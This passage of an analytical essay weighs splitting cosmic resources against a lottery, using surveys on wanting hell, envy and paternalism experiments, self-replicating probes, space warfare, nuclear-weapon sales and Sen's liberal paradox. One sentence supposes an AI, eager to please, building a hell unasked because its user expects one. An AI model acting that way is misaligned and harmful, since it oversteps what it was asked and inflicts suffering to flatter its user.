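Some people want others to suffer. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that their suffering is good in itself. Most retributivists would punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and not forever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns about movements that remove both limits, because advanced AI could let them create minds and torment them for as long as they liked. If B created its victims instead of seizing them from other shares, no one else would be physically affected, but almost everyone else would still object.

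The essay describes how either religious or secular motives could lead to such an outcome. A believer might build the hell described in scripture to make scripture literally true, or an AI eager to please might build one unasked because its user expects hell to exist. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have advocated this, and most would probably call it blasphemy. A secular movement could create a similar hell for people it considers traitors or counterrevolutionaries.

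Plain sadism is another possible motive. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, treat it as a matter of degree. Many people enjoy seeing a political opponent suffer a minor mishap, but only a few would enjoy watching torture. They worry that one of those few might gain power and use advanced technology to create suffering on an unprecedented scale.

If B wants its enemies to suffer, it is hard to offer B a painless substitute. B might accept a lifelike imitation if it only wants to watch them suffer, but not if it believes that justice requires them to suffer.

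### Utopias that others count as worse than nothing

A party may see nothing wrong with a use of its share that others abhor. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes people with "fussy" preferences, who approve of so few possible worlds that almost anything another party builds will offend them. For example, if utilitarians filled their galaxies with extremely happy digital minds, religious fundamentalists elsewhere might regard these minds as abominations, even though they would never meet one.

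Sometimes each party abhors the other's use of its share. If each minds the other's utopia in proportion to its size, an equal split is still no worse for either than a lottery. So the commenter on *Stratified Utopia* who raised this problem was too quick to conclude that two people with such opposed utopias "just can't compromise".

*Stratified Utopia* describes contested sacred sites as a more common difficulty. The Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism, and some people on each side would mourn if the other got its way there. This is partly an ordinary dispute over one location, and giving either side more land elsewhere would not settle it.

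Eliezer Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) combines several of these conflicts. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their young, who are already sentient, and regard this as the core of morality. The Super Happy People have abolished pain among themselves and will not tolerate it anywhere. The Babyeaters horrify the humans, and both horrify the Super Happy People. None of the three species is short of space, and the Babyeaters' practice does the humans no physical harm.

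The Super Happy People are by far the most powerful, and they propose to alter all three species. The Babyeaters would eat only young that can't yet feel anything, humans would lose the capacity for pain, and both humans and the Super Happy People would take up a harmless version of baby-eating. In one ending humanity gives in. In the other, the crew blow up a star to cut off the route to the human worlds, killing a huge number of people. Dividing the galaxy would not have satisfied the Super Happy People, because they care whether pain exists anywhere, including in the other species' shares.

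### What each view implies about harm

The case for a split depends on how the harm to an objector, judged by the objector's moral view, grows with the other party's share. The table assumes that B devotes a fixed fraction of its resources to the abhorrent use. It compares only the harm to A, not how much A values its own share.

| How A judges B's share | Shape of the harm | Less harmful for A on average |
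|---|---|---|
| Adds up all the suffering in it | Linear | Neither |
| Finds any instance intolerable | Jumps at the first unit, then stays flat | Lottery |
| Thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get | Rises, then flattens | Lottery, by a wide margin if the stock is large |
| Can live with a small enclave but dreads a world dominated by it | Rises faster and faster | Split |

Taken literally, the view that any instance is intolerable implies that only the existence of suffering matters, not the amount. B's portion then makes no difference if some suffering exists elsewhere that nobody can prevent. The objection is decisive only when B's portion would contain the only suffering, or the only suffering that anyone could have stopped. Many people who call a practice intolerable probably mean that every instance is terrible. In that case two instances are worse than one, and the harm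 rises steeply and roughly in proportion to the number of instances.

A sacred value can also produce a jump. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes people who refuse to trade such a value for anything, as though it were infinitely important. If an abomination is infinitely bad, the expected harm is infinite under both the split and the lottery, so expected utility can't rank them. A party might then compare the chances of avoiding the abomination altogether, which are zero under the split and equal to the party's claim under the lottery.

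If harm levels off as suffering increases, the harm from B's share also depends on how much suffering exists elsewhere. With the bounded function K(1 − e^(−Y)), where Y is total suffering, an existing amount Y₀ multiplies the harm from B's share by e^(−Y₀) but doesn't change the shape of the harm curve. Someone with this view would object less to B's plans as the rest of the world got worse, which many people would count against the view.

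On other moral views, how bad an outcome is depends on the proportion of minds that suffer. Suppose A holds such a view, and B's portion contains d times as many minds per unit of resources as A's. If every mind in B's portion suffers and none in A's does, the fraction that suffers after an equal split is d/(d + 1). When d = 9, this is 90 per cent, compared with an average of 50 per cent in an even lottery. If A's portion is instead nine times as dense as B's, so that d = 1/9, the fraction after a split is 10 per cent. Someone with this view could therefore prefer either the lottery or the split, depending on how densely populated each portion is.

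### Half the suffering or an even chance of all of it

If the suffering B causes is proportional to its share, a strict suffering-minimiser, who wants only to minimise expected suffering, is indifferent between an equal split and an even lottery for the whole stock. Suppose B would create 1,000 tormented minds with the whole stock, or 500 with half. An equal split results in 500 for certain, and an even lottery results in either 1,000 or none, which is 500 on average.

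Many people would not be indifferent between the split and the lottery, because the split guarantees that B torments hundreds of minds, while the lottery might prevent it altogether. But someone who gives extra weight to the chance of having no victims must sometimes accept more suffering on average, for example by preferring an even chance of 1,100 victims to a certain 500. Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst case may also accept more suffering on average, for example by choosing a certain 550 victims over an even chance of 1,000. If chance decides which possible victims B creates, each of the 1,000 faces the same 50 per cent risk under the split and the lottery, so it's hard to see on whose behalf a minimiser should prefer either one.

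This defence has a gap, because the judgement that 1,000 equally tormented minds are twice as bad as 500 is about certain outcomes and doesn't settle how to rank gambles. A person could add up suffering and still be cautious about risk, with a harm function that is convex in the total. Indifference follows if the person adds up suffering and is neutral about risk.

The indifference also disappears if B's cruelty doesn't grow with its resources. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* points out that someone who hates a man called Bob can torture the one Bob who exists, and would need very unusual beliefs to want trillions of copies of him. Suppose B has 100 such enemies and needs only a hundredth of the stock to torment them. As with any abhorrent use that B puts resources towards first, a strict minimiser then prefers the lottery, which leads to 50 victims on average, to the split,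 which leads to 100. Both totals are much smaller than they would be if B were a fanatic who wanted the largest possible hell, but the split compares worse with the lottery.

When harm is linear in B's share, a suffering-minimising A is indifferent between an equal split and an even lottery, which is useful in bargaining. If B has square-root utility, it prefers any share above a quarter to the lottery. Offering B 40 per cent would reduce the expected number of victims from 500 to 400, and offering just over a quarter would bring it close to 250. A should therefore still want a split if it can get better terms than an equal one.

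### Paying to make others poorer

Experiments show that many people care what strangers have, even when it doesn't affect them. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) studied 116 people, mostly students, in anonymous groups of four. The participants won money by betting, and the experimenters openly gave two people in each group an arbitrary bonus. Everyone could then pay between 2 and 25 pence for each pound of other people's money they wanted to destroy. They could gain nothing by doing so, and they made only one real decision, so they had no reputation to build.

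In the main sessions, 62.5 per cent of participants burned other participants' money, and the average participant lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings this way. The price of burning had little effect until it reached 25 pence. Participants without a bonus considered whether others deserved their money, while those with a bonus seemed partly to be retaliating in advance against burning they expected. In a later version, described in *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo carried out the decisions of only one randomly chosen participant. Almost half of the participants still burned money, and they eliminated about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. The lower figures may reflect a weaker motive for retaliation, since a participant whose decision counted could not also be a victim.

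People may be more hostile when they decide as a group. The magazine Nautilus describes recent experiments at Linköping University in Sweden in which people chose between 40 each for themselves and an anonymous peer, or 40 for themselves and 50 for the peer. In another version, the generous option also raised their own payment to 41. When deciding alone, 57 per cent refused to let the peer have more, compared with 68 per cent in majority votes. The refusal rate was about midway between the two when members of 49-person groups were told that one of them, chosen at random, would decide. The researchers found the effect of voting in two studies.

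Gustav Tinghög, one of the researchers, calls this envy, though some participants may have liked equality. The voting result matters for dividing resources because large parties such as states and movements would probably decide collectively. If voting makes people less generous towards outsiders, these parties may care more about each other's shares than their members do individually.

Most people still seem to care a little about strangers' welfare. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which estimates how much weight people give to others' payoffs, finds more antisocial people than earlier studies did, but they are a minority. The typical person outside that minority gives a stranger's payoff about a ninth of the weight they give their own.

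An aversion of one ninth, or about 0.11, would rarely defeat a split between parties who were risk-averse about their own shares. Under square-root utility, even an all-or-nothing objection defeats an equal split only when its strength reaches about 0.414.

### Objecting to how others use what they have

Burning experiments mainly measure resentment of what others own, so experiments on paternalism give better evidence of objections to how others use it. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020), some participants decided which payments others could choose from. The most patient option might pay nothing that day and 15 after six months, while less patient options paid something that day but less in total.

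When the patient option was available, 15 per cent of the deciders withheld the option of taking 2 on the day and 9 later, and 31 per cent withheld the option of taking 4 on the day and 2 later, although they could have written a message advising against an option instead. They mostly believed that the restrictions helped, and patient deciders imposed more patience on others. Their choices also predicted whether they supported policies affecting only other people, such as a tax on alcohol or limits on high-interest loans in a neighbouring country.

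Economists call a transaction repugnant if some people want to make it and others, who aren't directly affected, want to prevent it. In *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), Julio Elias, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis surveyed Americans about paying kidney donors, varying how many extra transplants the payments would bring. Many respondents supported or opposed payment regardless of the number, but about a fifth would switch to supporting it if there were enough extra transplants. Opposition that no benefit can change resembles a sacred value. However, the survey varied the benefits of paying donors rather than how many donors were paid, so it doesn't show how the harm to respondents grows as the practice becomes more common.

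### How many people would build a hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked about the most extreme preference directly. The survey covered 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the analysis included the 1,084 who met the inclusion criteria. One item was the statement that, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

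Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met three conditions: they agreed with this, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and separately said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved such pain forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19 and 25 per cent met all three. When the first condition was instead that respondents would personally create a system of eternal pain if they could, the ranges were 7 to 11 per cent and 16 to 23 per cent.

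Someone clicking at random would seldom meet all three conditions, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the results. But the analysis excluded almost two thirds of the sample, many people answered inconsistently, and the online samples didn't represent their countries. Translation may have changed what the questions meant. People also answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and agreeing with a statement about hell has no consequences for them. Wanting hell to exist correlated only moderately with a measure of sadism (0.25) and with items on ideological fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), so the people who wanted it weren't simply a small group of cruel people.

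Even the lowest figures would matter if everyone received an equal share of the cosmos. Suppose people who want an eternal hell have a claim to 11 per cent of the resources, which is enough to build one, and everyone else acts as a single party with an all-or-nothing objection and square-root utility. By the earlier formula, this majority prefers the lottery once k exceeds 1/√0.89 − 1, or about 0.06. The minority would still prefer the split, which gives it a utility of 0.332, compared with 0.11 from the lottery.

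### From a few pounds to galaxies

The stakes in laboratory experiments are tiny. Zizzo and Oswald's participants began the burning stage with about £11 on average if they had received a bonus and £6 if they had not, so nobody could ruin a rival or lose anything important. The envy measured in such experiments may fade once everyone is enormously rich, since a person who owns a galaxy may not mind that a neighbour owns one too.

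Moral objections may instead become more important, because moral wants tend to level off more slowly than selfish ones, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also argues. If someone's own wants level off and their concern about how others use their shares doesn't, the nine-to-one ratio between them can't last, and the concern could eventually make up most of what the person still wants from a deal.

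The experiments also measure how often people object, and sometimes how much they will pay, but not how the harm grows with the amount. None of them asked participants to choose between a guaranteed moderate amount of something they hated and a gamble between a lot of it and none. That choice would show whether people prefer a split or a lottery, and researchers could test it with ordinary objections. The existing evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that people care only about their own portions, but it can't show how often a split would fail.

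### Whether hostile values would survive reflection

Before people divide the cosmos, they might have a long time to reflect, with advice from AI. If reflection removed their hostile values, most of the uses listed here would never occur. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that reflection would largely remove such values in almost everyone, including brutal rulers. According to the paper, most people would probably choose a world full of flourishing beings once they were secure and well informed.

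On this account, dictators do much of what they do to keep power. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush rivals, whatever he would prefer, and he would stop once nobody could overthrow him. The essay adds that people exaggerate how depraved foreign leaders are, and that reaching the top selects mainly for competence. In the comments, its author also says that people with intact minds would want true beliefs, so hatred based on a falsehood would tend to disappear. The author puts the chance that this optimism is right about Putin above 90 per cent.

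Some commenters doubt that cruelty is usually a means to something else. One argues that many people enjoy having power over others and an outgroup to mistreat, so they might choose worlds that deliberately include victims. A religious zealot might still want a hell after losing faith in God, because it had become part of their picture of a just world.

Another commenter suggests that sadists want only the feeling of power and would accept it without victims. People watch films for the feeling too, and stop when they no longer enjoy them, whereas parents go on caring for their children even when it is miserable. The essay's author is wary of this idea, because one could describe every preference the same way, as a wish for the pleasure of satisfying it. If the commenter is right, sadism would be one of the easier hostile values to accommodate.

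*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* criticises the idea of idealised preferences more directly. CEV involves asking what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were, and a fanatic may wish to be more zealous. Someone who believes in absolute revelation may also reject the premise that learning more should change their mind. Around 30 per cent of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them.

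The essay imagines a theocrat who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. If it served his preferences instead, it might reshape the world to fit his beliefs. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts such people with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and would in principle be open to reflection and compromise.

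The two sides also disagree about who gains power. The optimistic essay's author thinks that true fanatics can't hold high office, because someone with a badly broken mind couldn't keep such a competitive position. The historical record counts against this. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and Althaus and Baumann list many dictators with clearly malevolent traits. They also report that such traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. This is some evidence that cruelty isn't just a mistake, although ordinary ageing is a poor test of what unlimited reflection would do.

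The optimistic case mainly addresses whether a future shaped by a bad person would be better than an empty one, and it is stronger on that question than as a defence of splitting resources. A vast civilisation with a small torture chamber in it might be better than an empty future, but it would not satisfy a party that finds any torture intolerable. This party could still prefer a lottery to a split. Reflection that only reduces the amount of cruelty may therefore do little to make a split acceptable. It would have to remove the cruelty altogether, or make it such a low priority for B that B never used any of its share for it.

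Reflection could also change the objectors. Ambuehl and colleagues found that people were less restrictive towards those who said they were content with their impatience than towards those who were unhappy about it. They also found that people wrongly assumed others would choose much as they would. Some objections to how others live may rest on similar mistakes, and better information would weaken them. Other objections would probably survive but take a different form. Someone who can't bear even one victim might decide on reflection that ten victims are ten times as bad as one. The harm would then be linear, and the objection would no longer be a reason to prefer the lottery, even if the other party's plans had not changed.

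## Hostile replicators and other effects that cross borders

A party with no moral objection to what its neighbour does may still have good reason to refuse a split, because the neighbour could take or destroy its share. In space, the main worry is a *hostile replicator*, a self-copying system that expands into resources held by others, such as a probe that lands on an asteroid, builds more probes from the rock and sends them to the next star. "Hostile" describes the effect and implies no malice, so the term also covers copies of a harmless mining probe that cross the border because of a fault.

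A replicator causes a *spillover*, a physical effect of one party's use on another's resources or safety. A spillover differs from moral abhorrence because it depends on something crossing between the two portions. If nothing could cross, A would no longer worry about B's replicators but would still have a moral objection to any suffering on B's side. In the earlier formula, a replicator reduces x, the amount A has left, instead of adding to the harm h(y).

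### The overrun calculation

Suppose B's replicators overrun A's half with probability r and leave A nothing. With equal claims and square-root utility, the split is worth 0.707 × (1 − r) to A, and the lottery is still worth 0.5. A prefers the split only if r is below 0.293 (1 − 0.5/0.707).

The lottery's value doesn't depend on r, because if A wins, B has no resources from which to launch replicators, and if B wins, A has nothing left for them to take. This assumes that losing the draw disarms B. If B could still overrun a victorious A with probability q, the lottery would be worth only 0.5 × (1 − q). A should therefore count only the extra danger that the split creates. A threat that is equally likely under both arrangements, such as an attack by aliens, gives A no reason to prefer the lottery.

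A party with a claim p does better with the lottery once the extra risk from dividing exceeds 1 − √p, which is 0.684 for a tenth of the stock and 0.051 for nine tenths. But a party with nine tenths has a neighbour with only a tenth, who would presumably find it harder to attack. If A's utility is linear, any extra risk makes the lottery better.

A larger share can compensate A for the danger, though it couldn't compensate A for an all-or-nothing moral objection. If r is 0.4, an equal split is worth 0.424 to A, but 70 per cent of the stock is worth √0.7 × 0.6, or 0.502. The remaining 30 per cent is worth 0.548 to B, so both do better than in the lottery.

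Limiting the damage also helps. A could lose up to half its portion for certain and still be no worse off than in the lottery, but a 30 per cent chance of losing everything would make it worse off. If r is 0.2, A would give up as much as 36 per cent of its portion for a perfect defence, since √(0.5 × 0.64) equals 0.707 × 0.8.

B's view of the split depends on what happens to the resources A loses. If B gets them, the split is worth 0.707 × (1 − r) + r to B, which is more than 0.707, so B favours the split however dangerous it is for A. If each party has the same chance r of seizing everything from the other, the split is worth 0.707 × (1 − 2r) + r to each. This never falls below 0.5, because even in the worst case, when r = 0.5 and one party is certain to seize everything intact, the split amounts to a delayed winner-takes-all lottery.

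So equally matched parties would prefer the lottery only if the conflict destroyed something. Replicators could cause such a loss by escaping everyone's control and consuming both halves. If the probability of this were above 0.293, and the lottery carried no such risk, both parties would prefer the lottery.

### Attack and defence over distance

The size of r depends partly on whether attacking a portion takes fewer resources than defending it. Conflict is *defence-dominant* if an attacker must use much more than the defender to succeed, and *offence-dominant* if the attacker has the advantage. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge imagines a war between two galaxies whose civilisations have reached the limits of technology. He concludes that the attacker would need far more matter and energy than the defender, provided that both are equally capable and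 paranoid and nothing travels faster than light.

The reason is mostly distance. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so an attacker there sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but it would almost certainly miss a habitat that changed course at random. A projectile could steer towards its target, but at 90 per cent of the speed of light it would arrive more than a quarter of a million years after the light from its launch, and the defender would only have to nudge it off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, and its exhaust would be visible for a very long time.

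Other writers think attackers have the advantage. Branwen (2009) argues in *Colder wars* that every planetary system is open to surprise attack, above all by asteroids large enough to shatter a planet. On this account, fortifications are impossible and the victim may never learn whom to retaliate against. Goodman finds in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that current advances in weapons, mobility and surveillance favour the attacker, although he thinks the US Space Force could offset this by putting defence first.

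Much of this disagreement is about scale. Goodman is writing about today's militaries, whose satellites are close together, while Branwen's targets are planets, which can't dodge. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, treats distance as the deciding factor. He warns that giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth, but says the greater distances farther out make such fast strikes impossible. The essay notes that a slow beam could be just as deadly if it eventually reached its target. Such a beam would hit a planet but probably miss a moving habitat.

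A border between galaxies may therefore be safe even if a border between two halves of the solar system is not. This is a problem for any plan that divides nearby resources finely, such as by giving each faction some of the asteroids.

Replicators are also harder to stop than projectiles. A projectile that misses is no longer a threat, but a single probe that lands unnoticed can build an army near its targets from the defender's own matter. The defender has to find every probe, even while other weapons are destroying its sensors.

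JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, thinks that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilisation, and that the chance of someone releasing them accumulates across many independent actors. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replies that a civilisation could defend itself against such probes. Even if the commenter is right about any one attack, the number of neighbours matters. Suppose n parties with square-root utility share the stock equally, and each of A's neighbours independently has a chance r of overrunning it. The split is then better for A only if

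(1 − r)^(n − 1) > 1/√n

| Number of parties | Highest risk per neighbour at which A still prefers the split |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29.3% |
| 10 | 12.0% |
| 100 | 2.3% |

The risk also accumulates. At one chance in a million per century, the total passes 29.3 per cent after about 35 million years, which is short compared with the billions of years that a division of the galaxies might last. A party overrun at that point has already used its portion for a long time, so the calculation overstates the loss if early years count as much as later ones. But if most of the value lies in the distant future, the annual risk has to keep falling for the split to remain attractive.

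Writers disagree about the overall danger. In Nautilus, the philosopher Torres uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". *Stratified Utopia* gives only a 30 per cent chance that a division of the cosmos between mundane and exotic values would persist once made, the lowest of its four estimates. The essay lists offence-dominant conflict and unenforceable agreements among the ways the division could fail.

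Strong defences also have a drawback for parties with moral objections. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. The same defences that would protect A from B's replicators would also prevent outsiders from shutting down B's torture chambers.

### Growing faster than the neighbour

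Millidge's result assumes that the parties are equally capable, which may not be true when they first divide the resources. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make that lead permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. The energy available there is perhaps a billion times what the Earth receives from the Sun, so the leader could come to dominate everyone else without military action.

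Self-replicating industry could make such a lead grow very fast. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a colony of a billion kilograms, doubling every month, could take Mercury apart in about four years. The estimate leaves out constraints such as waste heat. With monthly doubling, a party with a year's head start would be about 4,000 (2¹²) times as large as its rival.

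A split limits this growth because each party eventually uses up its portion, which lets the slower one catch up. In the example, A catches up a year after B has filled its half. Until then, B is far stronger, and a defence that works between equals may fail against an attacker thousands of times larger. The risk to A is therefore likely to be greatest at the start, and A can reduce it by insisting that both parties begin building at the same time.

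The parties might also divide resources that neither has reached yet. A's claim to a distant galaxy then depends on B keeping its promise to stay away, and B's probes could get there first without fighting anyone. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlement assuming that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, so each goes to whoever lands first. If colonists differ enough in their values and act independently, those who travel fastest come to dominate the frontier, whatever their founders wanted. They use their resources to launch more probes, most of which are lost on the way. At the front, an average of only one probe from each colony survives to found another.

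If Hanson is right, an unenforced split harms A even if B never attacks. A has to join the race or lose its share, and joining may use up much of what A wanted to keep.

The damage may be smaller than this suggests, because a party can travel fast without valuing speed for its own sake. Instructions to build something worthwhile after the race would add very little to a probe's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. A patient party could compete until the end and use its resources afterwards. Its probes would have to preserve their goals through many rounds of copying, but error-correcting codes make accidental changes much rarer in digital data than in genes.

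The number of rounds also matters because each one gives selection another chance to change the settlers' values. According to *Space races*, a paper on how quickly civilisations could settle the universe, Hanson's colonists make short hops, so they go through many generations. Settlers who launched probes directly at distant galaxies would go through only a few, so their original values would be more likely to survive.

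Hanson's later work leaves room for an agreement. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or use them sparingly depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Tomasik suggests that all parties could coordinate by sending out the same probes carrying an agreed compromise, so that nobody can cheat by settling more than their share. He also suggests putting a balanced mix of factions in every galaxy to keep one another in check, but this puts rivals close together, where attack is easiest. Tomasik notes that some galaxies might slide into conflict and lose some of their factions.

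### Noticing in time

Early detection matters more against replicators than against other weapons because replicators grow exponentially. A one-tonne probe that doubled its mass every month would weigh about a million tonnes after 20 months. A defender that could easily destroy the probe in the first year might be unable to contain it by the third.

At the speed assumed for Mercury, a colony could consume a planet in about the time light takes to travel from the Sun to the nearest star. Observers in the next star system would see the colony land only when it had nearly finished. A would therefore need sensors and weapons in every system it owned, including those it wanted to leave wild or empty. If A watched B's factories instead, it would need a way to inspect them and to act on any violation it found.

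Early warning would not help against some of the other dangers on JordanStone's list. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If B could trigger it, A's defences would be useless and B would lose its own portion too. Such a risk can make both parties prefer a single owner, provided that one owner would be more careful than two. The commenter who thinks replicators can be stopped also thinks most of the remaining galactic disasters depend on shaky assumptions about physics.

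Messages can cross borders as well. *Stratified Utopia* warns that beings in distant galaxies might change the values of people nearer the Earth by offering trades, presenting arguments or revealing that they exist. It proposes firewalls to block these messages. Through such messages, a party could lose what it cared about while keeping all its territory, although its members might by then be glad of the change.

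### Paying to keep an object from a rival

All these dangers make a party care who else gets resources, even if it has no use for them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies what happens when a seller exploits this. In the model, the seller has one indivisible object. Each buyer values owning it and suffers a loss if someone else gets it, and the size of the loss depends on who that is.

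Suppose two rival states each value a weapon at 10 and would lose 30 if the other had it. Each would pay up to 40, which is 10 to own the weapon plus 30 to keep it from the rival. If the rival didn't want the weapon, a state would pay at most 10. How much a buyer will pay therefore depends on what the seller would otherwise do with the weapon.

The seller can earn still more by selling to nobody. It tells each state that the weapon will go to its rival if the state refuses to pay. Each then pays almost 30 for the seller to keep the weapon, so the seller earns nearly 60 instead of 40. The states would both be better off if neither paid, since the seller would then keep the weapon and collect nothing. But if one refuses, the other can buy the weapon for just under 10, so neither can rely on the other to refuse.

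In general, the seller can charge each buyer its worst fear, meaning its loss if the object went to the buyer it would least like to have it. On top of this, the seller gains from a sale only if the new owner's value exceeds the total loss to everyone else. In symbols, if buyer i's value is πᵢ and its ownership costs buyer j an amount αᵢⱼ, the seller should sell to i only if

πᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ≥ 0

If no buyer passes this test, the seller does best to keep the object and collect the payments. This is also the efficient outcome, meaning that it gives the highest total value to everyone involved.

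The outcome can be inefficient if buyers have private information. Jehiel and colleagues analyse a case with two buyers, in which each buyer's value for the object and the harm its ownership would do to the other are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The seller does best to sell only if a buyer's value is above 3/4, compared with 1/2 if ownership did no harm. It therefore keeps the object 56 per cent of the time, and even buyers with no chance of getting it pay 3/8. But because the seller can't observe how dangerous each buyer is, it sometimes sells to one whose ownership does more harm than good.

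The paper's main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these weapons but feared they would spread. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. The example fits the model only loosely, because maintaining the arsenal would have cost Ukraine an estimated $5 billion or more a year, which was a reason to dismantle it even without payment.

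The seller will collect less unless buyers believe that it would arm their worst enemy if they refused, even if it later preferred not to. This threat is close to extortion. Jehiel and colleagues also assume that the parties can't control what a buyer does with the object. If they could, they might let a buyer have it for harmless purposes only.

### Dividing matter without dividing weapons

The auction result suggests that parties should decide who gets dangerous capabilities separately from who gets raw resources. A and B can each take half of the matter and energy, but half of a design for a fast replicator is useless, and giving each party a full copy doubles the number of parties who might release it. An equal split that included capabilities could therefore leave each party able to destroy the other's half of the resources.

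In the standard example, if B can overrun A with probability r, the split is worth 0.293r more to B and 0.707r less to A. If the two scales are comparable, the capability does more harm than good, and the efficient choice is to give it to nobody. B could then keep its half of the matter, and the risk of being overrun would no longer give A a reason to prefer the lottery.

However, replicators also have legitimate uses, and the parties may need them to settle their portions. The auction model has only two options, keeping the object from everyone or giving it to one buyer. Tomasik's common probes are a third option, in which the parties would share control of the replicators and divide the resources the replicators reach.

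Withholding a capability is also harder than withholding a missile. Ukraine could dismantle its warheads, but a party with half a galaxy and plenty of time could probably reinvent a replicator on its own. Keeping the capability from everyone would mean restricting what each party could build with its own share.

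## Which objections to another party's use should count

A party that fears its neighbour's replicators is defending its own share, and few people would deny its right to complain. Moral objections are harder to assess. A might be disgusted because B's people live in group marriages, or horrified because B creates minds to torment them. Both are cross-share preferences, and both could produce the same harm function h. Yet most people think that B may ignore the disgust but should stop tormenting the minds.

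A's willingness to accept a split depends on how A feels about it, even if the feeling is unreasonable. But whether B should change its plans, or an arbiter should make B change them, depends on whether A's objection is a good reason to do so. Economists and philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question of individual liberty, and much of the modern debate goes back to an example about a novel.

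### Lewd, Prude and one copy of a book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that letting people decide even a few private matters for themselves can conflict with what everybody wants. Two people, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel long notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd could read it, Prude could read it, or it could go unread.

| Rank | Prude's order | Lewd's order |
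|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book is indecent, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would get even more pleasure from Prude's discomfort.

Suppose each person has the final say over whether he reads the book. Lewd then decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it. Prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody does. Respecting both decisions therefore means ranking "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".

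But both of them prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it. According to the weak Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it, so "Prude reads it" must rank above "Lewd reads it". The ranking is now circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

Sen proved that this problem is general. No method of ranking outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, satisfy the weak Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. The economist Julian Blau later showed that the conflict arises only if people have "nosy" preferences, meaning preferences about what others do in their own spheres.

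An example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard is closer to a division of resources. Alice and Bob are neighbours who hate each other. Alice loves blue and hates red, while Bob loves green and hates yellow, but each cares most that the other's house is a colour its owner hates. If they choose separately, Alice paints her house blue and Bob paints his green. Both would prefer Alice's house to be red and Bob's to be yellow than to have this outcome.

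A split gives each party the same kind of control over its own portion, and it can have the same defect. In the earlier example of mutual all-or-nothing aversion, giving each party a private sphere leaves both worse off than drawing lots would.

### Giving up a right

Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights. If Lewd and Prude both prefer that Prude read the book, they can sign a contract to that effect, and a liberal has no obvious reason to stop them.

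Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, states the rule formally. A person with a right to x over y loses that right if the others could respond to x by moving to some further outcome z that the person likes no better than y. Each step of the move must be one that everybody prefers or that someone else has a right to make. Prude has a right to insist that nobody read the book, but Lewd would then use his own right to read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude therefore loses his right. Lewd keeps his because nobody reading the book is already his worst outcome. Removing Prude's right breaks the cycle, and the resulting choice is for Prude to read the book.

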